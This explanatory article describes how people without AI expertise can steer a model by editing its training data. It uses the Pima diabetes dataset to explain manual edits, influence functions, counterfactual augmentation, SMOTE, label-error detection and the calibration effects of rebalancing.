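# Steering a model by editing its training data: manual and automated methods for people without AI expertise

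## What does it mean to steer a model through its training data?

Data-centric steering means changing what a machine-learning model does by editing its training data and retraining it, while leaving the algorithm and its settings unchanged. Programmers have always cleaned data before training a model. The attempt to give this job to people who know the subject of the data but have little or no background in AI, such as nurses working on a model that predicts diabetes, is newer. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) use the term in this sense in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*.

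Their experiments, like most research on the subject, rely on one medical dataset, usually called the Pima diabetes data. It is small enough to use in explaining the basic vocabulary.

### A table, a label and a score

The data form a table of 768 rows, each describing one woman of Pima heritage, aged 21 or over, from a community near Phoenix, Arizona. Eight columns hold predictor variables, the facts a model uses to make its prediction, such as blood glucose, age and body mass index. The ninth column holds the label, the right answer for that row, which here is whether the woman developed diabetes within five years. The *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* file, which describes the data, defines diabetes as a glucose level of at least 200 mg/dl two hours into a glucose tolerance test, either at a survey examination or in routine care.

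A model contains adjustable values, called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts them until the model's predictions for the training records differ as little as possible from the labels. The model learns a rule such as "high glucose means high risk" from these records, without anyone writing it down, so changing the records can change the rule.

A model can do well on its training records and badly on new patients, so researchers hold some records back as a test set. In 1988 the first team to use the Pima data for machine learning trained an algorithm called ADAP on 576 records and tested it on the other 192. It flagged 76% of the women who became diabetic (its sensitivity) and cleared 76% of those who did not (its specificity). Its accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right, was therefore also 76%.

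The three figures are usually further apart, because of class imbalance. Of the 768 women, 500 have a negative label and 268 a positive one. A model that always answers "no diabetes" would be right for 65% of them but would identify none of the women with diabetes. Real models also favour the more common label, though less strongly. Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024), in *Medical-informed machine learning*, trained an ordinary neural network on the Pima data and got an accuracy of about 76%, but the network identified only 60% of the women with diabetes.

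### The impossible zeros

The description file wrongly lists missing values as "None". Hundreds of cells contain a zero that would be impossible in a living patient, evidently because nobody took or recorded the measurement. The counts below come from *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning*, except the one for body mass index. The paper's figure of 27 for that measurement conflicts with the 1.43% (11 women) that Sirocchi and colleagues report.

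| Predictor variable | Mean in the original file | Impossible zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pregnancies | 3.8 | none: zero is a real value |
| Plasma glucose after two hours | 120.9 | 5 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 69.1 | 35 |
| Skin fold thickness at the triceps (mm) | 20.5 | 227 |
| Serum insulin after two hours (μU/ml) | 79.8 | 374 |
| Body mass index | 32.0 | 11 |
| Diabetes pedigree function (a score for family history) | 0.5 | none |
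| Age (years) | 33.2 | none |

Almost half of the values in the insulin column are zeros that stand for missing measurements. They lower the average to 79.8, compared with about 156 among the 394 women with a real measurement. How much this harms the model depends on the algorithm. One that splits records into branches can put the zeros in their own branch, while one that multiplies each variable by a fixed number will treat them as extremely low insulin.

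The gaps also follow a pattern. Templ notes in *Synthetic Pima Indians Diabetes Data* that blood pressure, skin thickness and insulin are often missing together, and that the pattern is related to age.

Bhattacharya and colleagues chose the dataset partly to see whether healthcare workers could find and fix these faults. They avoided more complex health data that might have confused participants or made recruitment harder. That is sensible for a first experiment, but it means the standard test case has unusually visible errors in variables that any nurse knows.

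### Whose records they are

*Digital Natives* (Radin, 2017) traces how the medical records of the Akimel O'odham, known to researchers as Pima, became a standard exercise for programmers. The US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases had studied the Gila River community continuously since 1965 because of its very high rate of diabetes. Researchers converted part of the paper records into a machine-readable table, which Vincent Sigillito of Johns Hopkins University donated to a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, in 1990. The table was small and tidy, and by March 2017 its page had nearly 260,000 views. Programmers used it to tune algorithms for purposes unrelated to diabetes, including predicting manhole fires in New York.

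The women in the table had no say in any of this. In 2009 the Gila River community passed an ordinance on health research, which states that earlier studies had not respected the dignity of their subjects. According to Templ, the team that collected the data has since said that the table should never have been circulated and has asked people to stop redistributing it. The documentation of mlbench's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, a copy for users of the statistical language R, notes that the original no longer seems to be available from the Irvine repository. Other copies are still easy to find. Templ offers an artificial table with the same columns as a replacement, and warns that results computed on it are not evidence about diabetes.

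### The steering loop

*An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) describes the software used in the healthcare studies. Users repeat a cycle of four steps.

1. The user reads a dashboard. It shows the model's current accuracy, the number of records and the number of predictor variables. It also has data-centric explanations, which describe the training data (how the values of each variable are distributed, for instance, and an estimate of data quality), and model-centric explanations, which describe what the trained model relies on, such as a ranking of risk factors.
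2. The user edits the data. In manual steering she decides for herself which variables to keep and what range of values to allow. In automated steering, algorithms detect problems and propose corrections, and she only chooses which to apply.
3. The software trains the model again on the edited data.
4. The dashboard shows the new accuracy, the change from the previous score, and fresh explanations for the new data and the new model.

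Suppose a nurse notices a cluster of patients with a blood pressure of zero. She raises the lower limit for that variable, which removes those records from the training data. She then clicks to retrain the model and sees whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. If she dislikes the result, she can try another change. In the study comparing manual and automated steering, 74 healthcare experts had ten minutes and could retrain as often as they wished.

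The nurse controls the model indirectly, by changing the data it learns from rather than telling it how to treat a patient with low blood pressure. Training on the changed data sometimes has results she did not intend, and the refreshed explanations are there to help her notice them.

### Choosing, correcting and adding

Edits to training data differ in what they do to the table, whoever makes them.

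Choosing data means keeping some columns or rows and leaving out others. A user might drop skin thickness as a weak indicator, or exclude patients with implausible readings. Correcting data means changing existing values. For example, an algorithm might replace each impossible zero with the median of the real measurements. Adding data means putting in new rows. The Pima data contain 232 more negative than positive records, and one common remedy is to have an algorithm generate synthetic records of diabetic women from real ones until the two groups are the same size.

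You can often fix the same fault in more than one of these ways, and each has its own drawback. Excluding every woman with a zero in the insulin column removes 374 of 768 records. Dropping the column keeps all the women but loses 394 real measurements. Filling the gaps keeps all the records and measurements but adds 374 invented values. The best choice depends on how much insulin matters for the prediction and on why the values are missing, and you can learn only the first of these from the table.

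The manual screen in Bhattacharya and colleagues' system only lets users choose which patients and variables to include. A nurse who spots a false zero can exclude the patient or the whole variable, but cannot correct the value. Only the automated screen offers corrections and synthetic records, so a comparison of the two screens is also partly a comparison of different kinds of edit.

### Other ways to change a model

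Developers more often change the algorithm or its settings. ADAP, for example, produced a number between 0 and 1 for each woman, and its developers counted anything above 0.448 as a prediction of diabetes. Lowering that threshold would flag more women, both with and without diabetes, without changing the training data. Sirocchi and colleagues changed the formula that measures error during training. They gave four times the usual weight to women whose outcome agreed with two clinical rules (a high body mass index together with high glucose means diabetes, and low values of both mean health). The share of diabetic women that their network found rose from 60% to 72%, while accuracy fell by one percentage point.

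That example also shows how thin the boundary is, because putting four copies of each of those records into the training table would push training in much the same direction. The practical difference is that people can copy rows without the programming skills needed to rewrite an error formula.

People can steer a language model, a system trained to produce text, much more quickly by changing its prompt, the written instructions it receives with each request. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, contrast prompt edits, which developers can try in seconds, with fine-tuning, the slow and costly process of training an existing model further on new examples. Most of the practitioners they interviewed preferred prompts for that reason. However, changing a prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, and some models have no prompt to edit, such as a diabetes predictor that takes eight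 numbers as input.

Data-centric steering changes a model's weights through training. It is also possible to edit a trained model's weights directly, but the editor then has to know what each weight does. This is fairly easy in a scoring formula with one weight per variable, where reducing the weight for age makes age count for less. But when thousands or billions of weights act together in a network, working out what each one does is a research problem, and not a realistic task for someone without AI expertise, such as a nurse.

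### Where the idea came from

In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Fails and Olsen (2003) proposed that users should be able to train a classifier, look at its output and correct it, repeatedly. Their tool, Crayons, let designers with no knowledge of image processing teach a computer to classify parts of a camera image by painting on it. They had to modify standard learning algorithms to make them respond quickly enough for a design tool, as they explain in a companion paper, *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*.

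A user who paints over a mistake corrects the system but doesn't learn why it made the mistake. From 2010, Todd Kulesza, Simone Stumpf and colleagues worked on this problem through what they called explanatory debugging, in which the system explains its predictions so that users can understand it better and correct it more effectively. In an earlier experiment by Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008), keyword feedback made a classifier more accurate, but at first its behavior often fluctuated widely. Stumpf also co-authored the diabetes steering studies, which draw on the idea that explanation and correction belong together.

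The emphasis on data came from the data-centric AI movement. Bhattacharya and colleagues draw on two works from 2023, a survey by Daochen Zha and colleagues and a paper by Mazumder and colleagues. The movement's proponents argue that researchers have put most of their effort into better models and too little into better data, although no amount of tuning can fully make up for wrong or unrepresentative training records. Their work was mostly meant for technical specialists. Bhattacharya and colleagues combined the movement's methods with the older tradition of tools for ordinary users.

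### Who counts as a non-expert

"Non-expert" here means a non-expert in AI. The participants in these studies are doctors, nurses and paramedics who have looked after diabetic patients but have little or no training in machine learning. Such domain experts are worth involving because they know how the data come about. A nurse can see that a blood pressure of zero is an error but zero pregnancies is not, whereas a program that treated every zero as missing would delete correct values.

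The argument is plausible, but the zeros are weak evidence for it, because a programmer with a medical textbook can find them too. The mlbench package has long included a corrected version of the table, with the impossible zeros marked as missing and the zero pregnancies left alone. Medical knowledge also doesn't always improve accuracy. When Sirocchi and colleagues removed skin thickness on medical grounds, accuracy went from 76.2% to 77.0%. Filling gaps according to known causes of diabetes, instead of with medians, raised another model's accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0%. Neither gain was statistically significant. Sorting the measurements into clinical ranges such as "normal" and "high" lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 68.8%, which was not a significant change either, but it made the model's rules easier for a clinician to read.

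Those were tests of published knowledge that computer scientists had turned into code, with no clinician at the screen. A nurse may know things that aren't in any textbook, such as why staff at a particular clinic tend to skip the insulin test for some patients, and whether those patients differ from the rest.

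## How does a manual edit to the data change the model?

When a nurse acts on what she knows about her patients and edits the records, she changes the average error that training minimises. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write the aim of training as

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, and $z_i$ is record $i$, which consists of predictor values $x_i$ and a label $y_i$. The model's parameters are $\theta$. The loss $L$ measures how far the model's prediction for one record is from its label. The formula adds up the losses of all the records and divides by $n$. "Arg min" means the parameters that make this average as small as possible, written $\hat{\theta}$.

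An edit changes the terms of the sum, and with them the parameters that minimise it.

| Edit | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|
| Dropping a variable | All the terms stay, but each $x_i$ loses one value, so the prediction can no longer use it |
| Limiting a variable's range | Every term whose record lies outside the limits disappears |
| Deleting a record | One term disappears |
| Correcting a label | The term stays, but now measures the distance from the other answer |
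| Adding an example | A new term joins the sum; a copy of an existing record doubles that record's weight |

When a user drops a variable, the model may recover part of its information from related variables. If the user removes the number of pregnancies, for example, the model can still use age, which tends to rise with it. Deleting a record can have almost no effect if the model already predicts it well and many similar records remain, but deleting one that fits badly can change the model a great deal.

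### Ten patients and two false zeros

Suppose glucose is the only variable, and the rule assigns each patient to one of two groups, each represented by a single glucose value, by choosing the group whose value is nearer to hers. These two values are the parameters. If the loss is the squared distance between a patient's glucose and the value for her own group, the sum of the losses is smallest when each value is the mean of its group.

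Five diabetic women have recorded glucose values of 150, 160, 170, 0 and 0, where the zeros stand for missing tests. Five women without diabetes have values of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The diabetic mean is 96 and the other mean is 100, so the rule links low glucose to diabetes. It correctly classifies the two diabetic women with missing tests, but it classifies the women with 150, 160 and 170 as healthy and those with 90 and 95 as diabetic.

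| | With the zeros | Without the zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic mean | 96 | 160 |
| Non-diabetic mean | 100 | 100 |
| Cut-off, halfway between the means | 98 | 130 |
| The rule predicts diabetes | below the cut-off | above the cut-off |
| Patients classified correctly | 5 of 10 | 8 of 8 |

Removing two records reverses the rule, which then classifies all the remaining patients correctly. The example is extreme for glucose, which has few false zeros in the Pima data, but less so for insulin, which has more. The perfect score leaves out the two women whose records the user removed, and nobody knows whether their real glucose was above or below 130.

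Correcting a label moves both means. Suppose a check of the files shows that the woman with a glucose of 110 did develop diabetes. Moving her to the diabetic group lowers the diabetic mean from 160 to 147.5, the non-diabetic mean from 100 to 97.5, and the cut-off from 130 to 122.5. The rule still misses her, but it now flags a woman with a glucose of 125.

### Switches and sliders

In the prototype from KU Leuven in Belgium, a nurse would remove the two zeros with a slider. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) describes the manual screen. Each predictor variable has a switch that includes or excludes it and a slider that sets its lower and upper limits. Charts show how a variable's distribution changes as the nurse adjusts it. She can discard her changes or go back to the original data. A companion paper by Bhattacharya and colleagues mentions "data guardrails", which are meant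 to prevent abrupt changes to the training data.

Someone who considers diastolic blood pressure unimportant for predicting diabetes can switch it off, or lower the upper age limit if they think patients over 80 do not belong in the data. Experts differ on these judgements. One participant told Bhattacharya and colleagues that some endocrinologists might consider insulin important, while nurses do not. The two groups could train different models starting from the same data.

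A patient stays in the data only if their value for every variable is within the limits, so several modest limits can together remove a large part of the table.

The model in *EXMOS* was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. A tree divides patients at thresholds, such as a glucose level above 130. Removing records can shift a threshold, replace it with a split on another variable, or change nothing. A user can rarely predict which will happen, so she has to retrain the model to find out.

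### Estimating the effect of one record

Retraining is quick with 768 rows, but doing it once for every record is far too slow for a large network. Koh and Liang borrowed a shortcut from statistics, the influence function, which estimates how the parameters would change if one record $z$ were missing:

$$\hat{\theta}_{-z} - \hat{\theta} \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla_{\theta} L(z, \hat{\theta})$$

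On the left, $\hat{\theta}_{-z}$ stands for the parameters that training would find without $z$. On the right, $\nabla_{\theta} L(z, \hat{\theta})$ is the gradient of the record's loss, which measures how fast the loss changes with each parameter. It is large for records that the model fits badly. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss over all the records curves around $\hat{\theta}$. Its inverse, $H^{-1}$, makes the estimated change smaller for parameters that the other records constrain more tightly. To estimate how the error for a particular test patient would change, one multiplies the estimated parameter change by the gradient of that patient's loss.

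In the example of the ten patients, the diabetic mean is 96, so the squared distance of a zero record has a gradient of 2 × 96 = 192. Five of the ten records each contribute 2 to the curvature for that mean, which is therefore 5 × 2 / 10 = 1. The formula predicts that deleting one zero will raise the mean by 192/10 = 19.2, but the true rise is 24. For deleting both zeros it predicts 38.4, but the true rise is 64. The formula estimates the effect of a very small change in one record's weight, so it is poor when each record makes up a fifth of its group and much better when the group has thousands of records.

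Koh and Liang compared the method's predictions with the results of actual retraining. For a simple model trained on 55,000 images to recognise handwritten digits, the predicted and actual effects of removing single images matched closely. For a neural network that had not fully converged, the correlation between them was 0.86, even though the theory assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss.

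The formula also covers changing a record, which it treats as removing the old version and adding the new one. The visible size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Koh and Liang used the formula to design harmful edits to photographs of dogs and fish. They retrained only the top layer of an image network, which had classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Targeting each test image separately, they could reverse the prediction for 57% of those 591 by changing one of the 1,800 training images in a way no viewer could see. With ten changed images, they could reverse all but one.

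Estimating how much each training record influences the model can help a person decide which records to check first. Koh and Liang gave 10% of the emails in a spam dataset the wrong label, then simulated a reviewer who corrected the errors she found. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking emails at random or starting with those the model fitted worst.

The method is of little use to the nurse at the Leuven screen, though. A random forest lacks the smooth derivatives the formula needs, because decision trees change in jumps. Moving her sliders also tends to remove whole groups of patients, and Koh and Liang left the influence of large groups an open question.

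### Correcting the reason for a prediction

Switches and sliders can only remove data. Earlier researchers also tried edits that add data, including one for when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Correcting the label doesn't help in that case because it is already correct.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduces CAIPI, a method that lets the user correct the model's explanation of a prediction. CAIPI shows the user an example, the model's prediction and the parts of the example that most influenced the prediction. The user marks any part that should be irrelevant. The program then makes copies of the example with the same label but with random or alternative values in the marked part, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. A model that relies on the irrelevant part will make errors on these copies, so training pushes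 it to rely on other parts of the example.

One test of this used 70,000 small pictures of clothing, each with a grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the patch depended on the type of garment, while in the test pictures it was random. A neural network trained on these pictures relied on the patches and got only 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and adding more raised it above the 85% achieved by a rival method that changes the training formula.

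The program made these corrections itself and knew exactly where the patches were, so the experiment shows how well the edit works when it is done without error, but not whether users could do it. Teso and Kersting also found that the effect depends on the type of model. In another test, two different rules explained the labels equally well, and the simulated user's corrections favoured one of them. The counterexamples moved a classifier designed to rely on few features clearly towards that rule, but had little effect on a similar classifier without this preference, which could keep using both rules.

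### Rewriting a text to flip its label

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and positive reviews into negative ones. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. Workers spent about five minutes on each rewrite and earned $0.65 for it.

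In the original reviews, "horror" appeared more often in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, so simple models gave both words a high weight. The workers left such words alone because changing the genre does not change the reviewer's opinion. Each horror review they rewrote therefore had a second version that still contained the word but had the opposite label, so "horror" no longer helped predict the label.

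The table compares two training sets of equal size, one with 3,400 original reviews and the other with 1,700 originals and their rewrites. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network trained from scratch, and BERT is a larger language model already trained on a lot of other text. The figures are the percentages of test texts that each model classified correctly.

| Model and training data | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
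|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, originals only | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| Bi-LSTM, with rewrites | 81.5 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 68.7 | 86.2 |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, with rewrites | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The last three columns are the most interesting because their texts came from other websites and nobody had rewritten them. Both models did better on these texts. BERT gained less, perhaps because its earlier training had already included texts in which the misleading patterns did not hold. It also lost almost two points on ordinary film reviews.

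Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested rewritten examples on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They helped, but no more than a similar number of ordinary new examples, and they could make models less robust on difficult test cases.

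*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. People who make minimal edits tend to make the same few kinds. If they always change "eating" to "drinking", the model learns to rely on verbs and may miss a change from "two children" to "three children". Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' inference examples by type of edit and trained models on one type at a time. A model trained on inserted words scored 79% on other insertions, against 75% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. It scored only 55% on edits that changed a negation, against 69% for the model trained on ordinary examples. Joshi and He also proved, for a simplified linear model, that partial rewriting gives worse results than no rewriting if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

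The obvious remedy is to make more varied edits. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) had a language model make the edits with the help of related passages from real texts, and found that the edited examples improved performance on unfamiliar data more than other ways of adding examples did. *CATfOOD* (2023) used language models to write altered questions for a question-answering system, which then beat all the comparison systems on five of six unfamiliar datasets.

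### Novices who supply all the data

All these edits start from an existing dataset, but with *TofuML*, a toy-like cube from the University of Tokyo, the user records every example herself. Kawabe, Fukuda and colleagues (2025) designed it for people with no experience of machine learning. The user places the cube on one of six areas of a paper mat, each of which stands for an action such as shaking or turning left, and records a one-second sound. After a few recordings for each action, she presses a button to train the model. The cube then responds to new sounds by performing the action that best matches each one. If it makes mistakes, she can add more recordings and train the model again.

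In a laboratory comparison, 19 people tried the cube and a screen version with the same functions. On average, they preferred the cube on seven of eight questions, including enjoyment and sense of achievement, and rated the two about equal for ease of use. Another 41 people, aged 2 to 53, tried the cube at a science museum for an average of 18 minutes. Several worked out that more recordings helped, that gaps in a recording hurt, and that sounds should be easy to reproduce.

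Other participants made the mistake of choosing sounds that a person can easily tell apart but the model may not. One person recorded "go" for moving forward and "come back" for moving backward, both in the same voice. Another shook the maracas hard for one action and softly for another. The model compared acoustic features, and the two sounds in each pair may have had almost the same mean, which would make them hard to separate with the nearest-mean rule. Kawabe and colleagues suggest that users would have chosen better sounds if they had known what the model compares. It is unknown how much these mistakes affected accuracy, because each participant invented a different task and the researchers did not measure accuracy.

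### Where manual edits go wrong

The most common drawback of removing bad data is losing good data with it. With fewer records, chance differences between patients have more effect on the parameters. Six of the 30 healthcare workers whom Bhattacharya and colleagues interviewed for *EXMOS* wanted the system to emphasise how an edit changes the number of records. The researchers recommend a warning when the number falls sharply, because the model may then overfit (learn the quirks of a few patients) or underfit (miss real patterns). In their later comparison of manual and automated steering, some participants became sceptical when their own edits made the model worse. Bhattacharya and colleagues also caution that direct control over the data can introduce bias if no AI expert checks the result.

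An unusual value can be a typing error or a correct record of a rare form of the disease, and a user can't tell which from its distance to the other values. For example, the woman with a glucose of 110, whose corrected label is now "diabetic", looks like an error next to readings of 150, 160 and 170, and a user might well remove her. The rule would then get all seven remaining patients right, where before it got seven of eight. But the cut-off would rise from 122.5 to about 129, and the rule would miss a diabetic woman with a glucose of 125 whom it would otherwise have flagged.

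Limits on age or weight can also remove most of a group of patients, and the few who remain may be unrepresentative. Koh and Liang deliberately created such a case, using records of about 20,000 diabetic patients and a model that predicted who would soon be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of those who had not, which left four children, three of them readmitted. This removed only one record in a thousand, but the model then made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test set. The cause was hard to find from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 variables had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child. It was clear from the influence estimates. For one child whose outcome the model predicted wrongly, each of the four children left in the training data had 30 to 40 times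 as much influence as the next most influential patient.

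## How do automated corrections change the model?

In the Leuven prototype, automated corrections act on the same sum of losses as manual edits. But they often change hundreds of terms at once, and the nurse who chooses them sees only a summary of the changes.

### From fault to retrained model

In *EXMOS*, the software checks the training data for outliers, redundant records, strongly correlated variables, skewed distributions, drift and class imbalance. For each problem, it shows a score for the estimated impact, a picture of the data before and after correction, and a short explanation of how the problem can affect the model. The user selects which problems to correct and presses a button, and the software corrects the data and retrains the model.

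The impact score estimates how much a problem lowers the quality of the data, not how much correcting it will improve predictions. The user learns the correction's effect on predictions only after retraining the model. Bhattacharya and colleagues interviewed 30 healthcare workers, 12 of whom found automated corrections easier and faster than manual ones but harder to understand.

The researchers' two example corrections are removing redundant data and applying SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic records. The table lists common tests and corrections for all six problems.

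| Problem | Common test | Common correction |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | A value lies far from most others | Delete the record or replace the value |
| Duplicates | Two rows are identical | Keep one |
| Correlated variables | Two columns rise and fall almost together | Drop one |
| Skew | A variable has a long tail on one side | Take logarithms |
| Drift | Newer records differ from older ones | Train on recent records |
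| Class imbalance | One label is much more common | Add or remove records |

These tests use no medical knowledge. A popular test for outliers finds the range that holds the middle half of a variable's values and flags any value more than 1.5 times that range's width above or below it. In the Pima data, this catches the impossible zeros for glucose, blood pressure and body mass index, but misses all 601 zeros for insulin and skin thickness. More than a quarter of the values in each of those two columns are zero, so the middle half starts at zero and the test can't flag a zero as too low. For insulin, it flags readings above about 318, many of which may be genuine. A program that deleted every flagged record would remove women with very high insulin and keep the 374 whose insulin nobody recorded.

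### One score for six problems

The dashboard combines the problems into a single data quality score. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest giving each problem equal weight. The prototype labels a score above 80 good, one from 50 to 80 moderate, and one below 50 poor.

Suppose the software rates the data from 0 to 100 on each of the six problems and averages the ratings. A dataset with five perfect ratings and one zero scores 83, which counts as good, whether the zero is for skew or for drift. Drift can mean that the model was trained on patients quite unlike today's, but skew has little effect on a decision tree. Correcting skew by taking logarithms keeps the patients in the same order, so the tree can divide them just as it did before. The random forest in *EXMOS* and the LightGBM model that Bhattacharya and colleagues used to compare manual and automated steering both consist of decision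 trees. With either, a user could correct the skew, see the quality score rise, and get practically the same model.

Equal weighting also counts class imbalance as a defect, although an unbalanced table can be accurate. Adding synthetic diabetic women to the Pima data until they make up half the table would improve the score but make the data less representative of the women the researchers studied.

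The dataset has only 768 rows, so the software could apply each correction separately, retrain the model and show the user the result before she chooses. This would take a little computing time, but she would learn more about the likely effect than she does from the quality score.

### How SMOTE invents a patient

A program can balance the two groups by deleting 232 records of healthy women or by copying records of diabetic women, though copying may lead the model to learn the quirks of those particular women. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) proposed creating new records for the rarer group instead, a method they called SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique).

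Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, describe the procedure. The program takes a record $x_i$ from the rarer group and finds the five most similar records in the same group. It picks one of these neighbours, $x_j$, at random, draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and calculates

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda (x_j - x_i)$$

The new record lies on the straight line between the two real ones and has the same label. Suppose a diabetic patient has a body mass index of 32 and is 50 years old, her neighbour has a body mass index of 40 and is 30 years old, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The synthetic patient's body mass index is 32 + 0.25 × (40 − 32) = 34, and her age is 50 + 0.25 × (30 − 50) = 45. The same calculation gives the value in every other column.

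| | Patient | Neighbour | Synthetic patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 32 | 40 | 34 |
| Age | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Pregnancies | 6 | 3 | 5.25 |
| Insulin | 0 (not measured) | 160 | 40 |

Synthetic records can contain impossible values, such as 5.25 pregnancies. Rounding to 5 solves the problem. Without rounding, a decision tree could learn that a value between 5 and 6 means diabetes, because only synthetic records contain fractions and all of them are labelled "diabetic". That rule will never apply to a real patient. SMOTE-NC, a version of SMOTE for tables that mix numbers and categories, gives each synthetic record the most common category among the neighbours, so treating the number of pregnancies as a category would also avoid fractions.

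The insulin value is a worse problem because it looks plausible. A nurse could recognise the original zero as a missing measurement, but she cannot tell that the 40 came from a zero. Missing values must therefore be handled before rebalancing. Software that offers the two corrections as separate choices should enforce that order, since a user without training in AI has no reason to think of it.

Researchers have proposed many variants of SMOTE. ADASYN, for example, creates more synthetic records around members of the rarer group that have many neighbours from the other group. CTGAN, a neural network, learns to imitate whole records instead of drawing lines between patients. Intharah and colleagues examined 37 methods built on the SMOTE formula. In the papers that introduced these methods, they beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that such gains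 shrink when the learning algorithm is strong and the developer tunes the threshold for a positive prediction. Intharah and colleagues conclude that one more variant for tables of data should no longer count as a contribution in itself.

From a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE, they also estimate that 37% of users rebalance the whole dataset before setting aside the test set. A synthetic patient in the training data may then closely resemble the test patient it was made from, so the test no longer measures how well the model would do on new people.

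### Finding labels that are probably wrong

A program can flag an insulin level of zero because that value is impossible, but it can't find wrong labels this way, since either label is possible for almost any patient. It needs an estimate of the correct labels. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in a 2021 paper of that name, gets this estimate from a model trained on the same imperfect data.

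1. The program divides the records into, say, five parts. It trains a model on four of them and predicts the labels in the fifth, then repeats this until every record has predictions from a model that has not seen it.
2. For each label $j$, it calculates a threshold $t_j$, the average probability that the models gave to that label among the $n_j$ records that carry it:
$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\, y_i = j} \hat{p}_j(x_i)$$
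3. It looks for records whose probability for some label reaches that label's threshold, and treats that label as the probable true one. If a record reaches both thresholds, the more probable label wins.
4. It counts how often each given label goes with each probable true label, and scales the counts to match the number of records with each given label. This yields an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong.
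5. It removes about that many of the most doubtful records, or lists them for a person to check, and the developer trains the model again.

Suppose the threshold is 0.65 for "diabetic" and 0.75 for "healthy". A woman labelled healthy whose predicted probability of diabetes is 0.80 counts as a probable error. Another woman labelled healthy has a predicted probability of diabetes of 0.55. Diabetes is the more likely label for her, but she reaches neither threshold, so the program leaves her out of the count. Separate thresholds adjust for a model that may be less confident about one label than the other, which is common when one group is smaller.

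The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the patient's true condition. That is doubtful in medicine, because a woman who rarely sees a doctor is more likely to have undiagnosed diabetes, and she may also differ from other patients in age or weight.

The program also can't distinguish a wrong label from an unusual patient. In the example of the ten patients, it would probably flag the correct label of the diabetic woman with a glucose of 110. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. When people checked the flagged labels, they found that about 51% were wrong. The method is therefore very good for choosing which labels to check, but rather poor for correcting them automatically. Patient records are also harder to check than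 photographs. Nobody can tell from eight numbers whether a woman later developed diabetes, so the nurse would need the patient's file.

### Why balanced data can exaggerate risk

A clinician may want to know a patient's risk, not just a yes-or-no prediction. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should develop the disease. A model is well calibrated if this holds across its range of predictions.

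Rebalancing disturbs calibration because it makes the disease more common in the training data than it really is. If a program copies diabetic women until the groups are equal, a model that fits the new data well will multiply each patient's odds by the ratio of healthy to diabetic women in the original data. For the Pima data the ratio is 500/268, or about 1.87. A woman with a true risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.47, so the model gives her a risk of 32%. The distortion is far larger for rare outcomes. If 3.2% of patients die, the ratio is about 30, and a patient with a true risk of 1% gets a prediction of 23%.

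Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested this on ten clinical datasets, including the Pima data, with a total of 605,842 patients. They trained various types of model on the original data and on three balanced versions, one made with SMOTE, one by copying patients from the smaller group, and one by deleting patients from the larger group. They left the test data unchanged.

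None of the three methods made the models better at ranking patients by risk. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. It fell by 0.01 with SMOTE, 0.002 with copying and 0.004 with deletion, though the drop with deletion was not statistically significant. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (coded as 0 or 1), rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. These increases are large, since for an outcome that affects 5% of patients, giving everyone a risk of 5% would yield a Brier score of only 0.0475.

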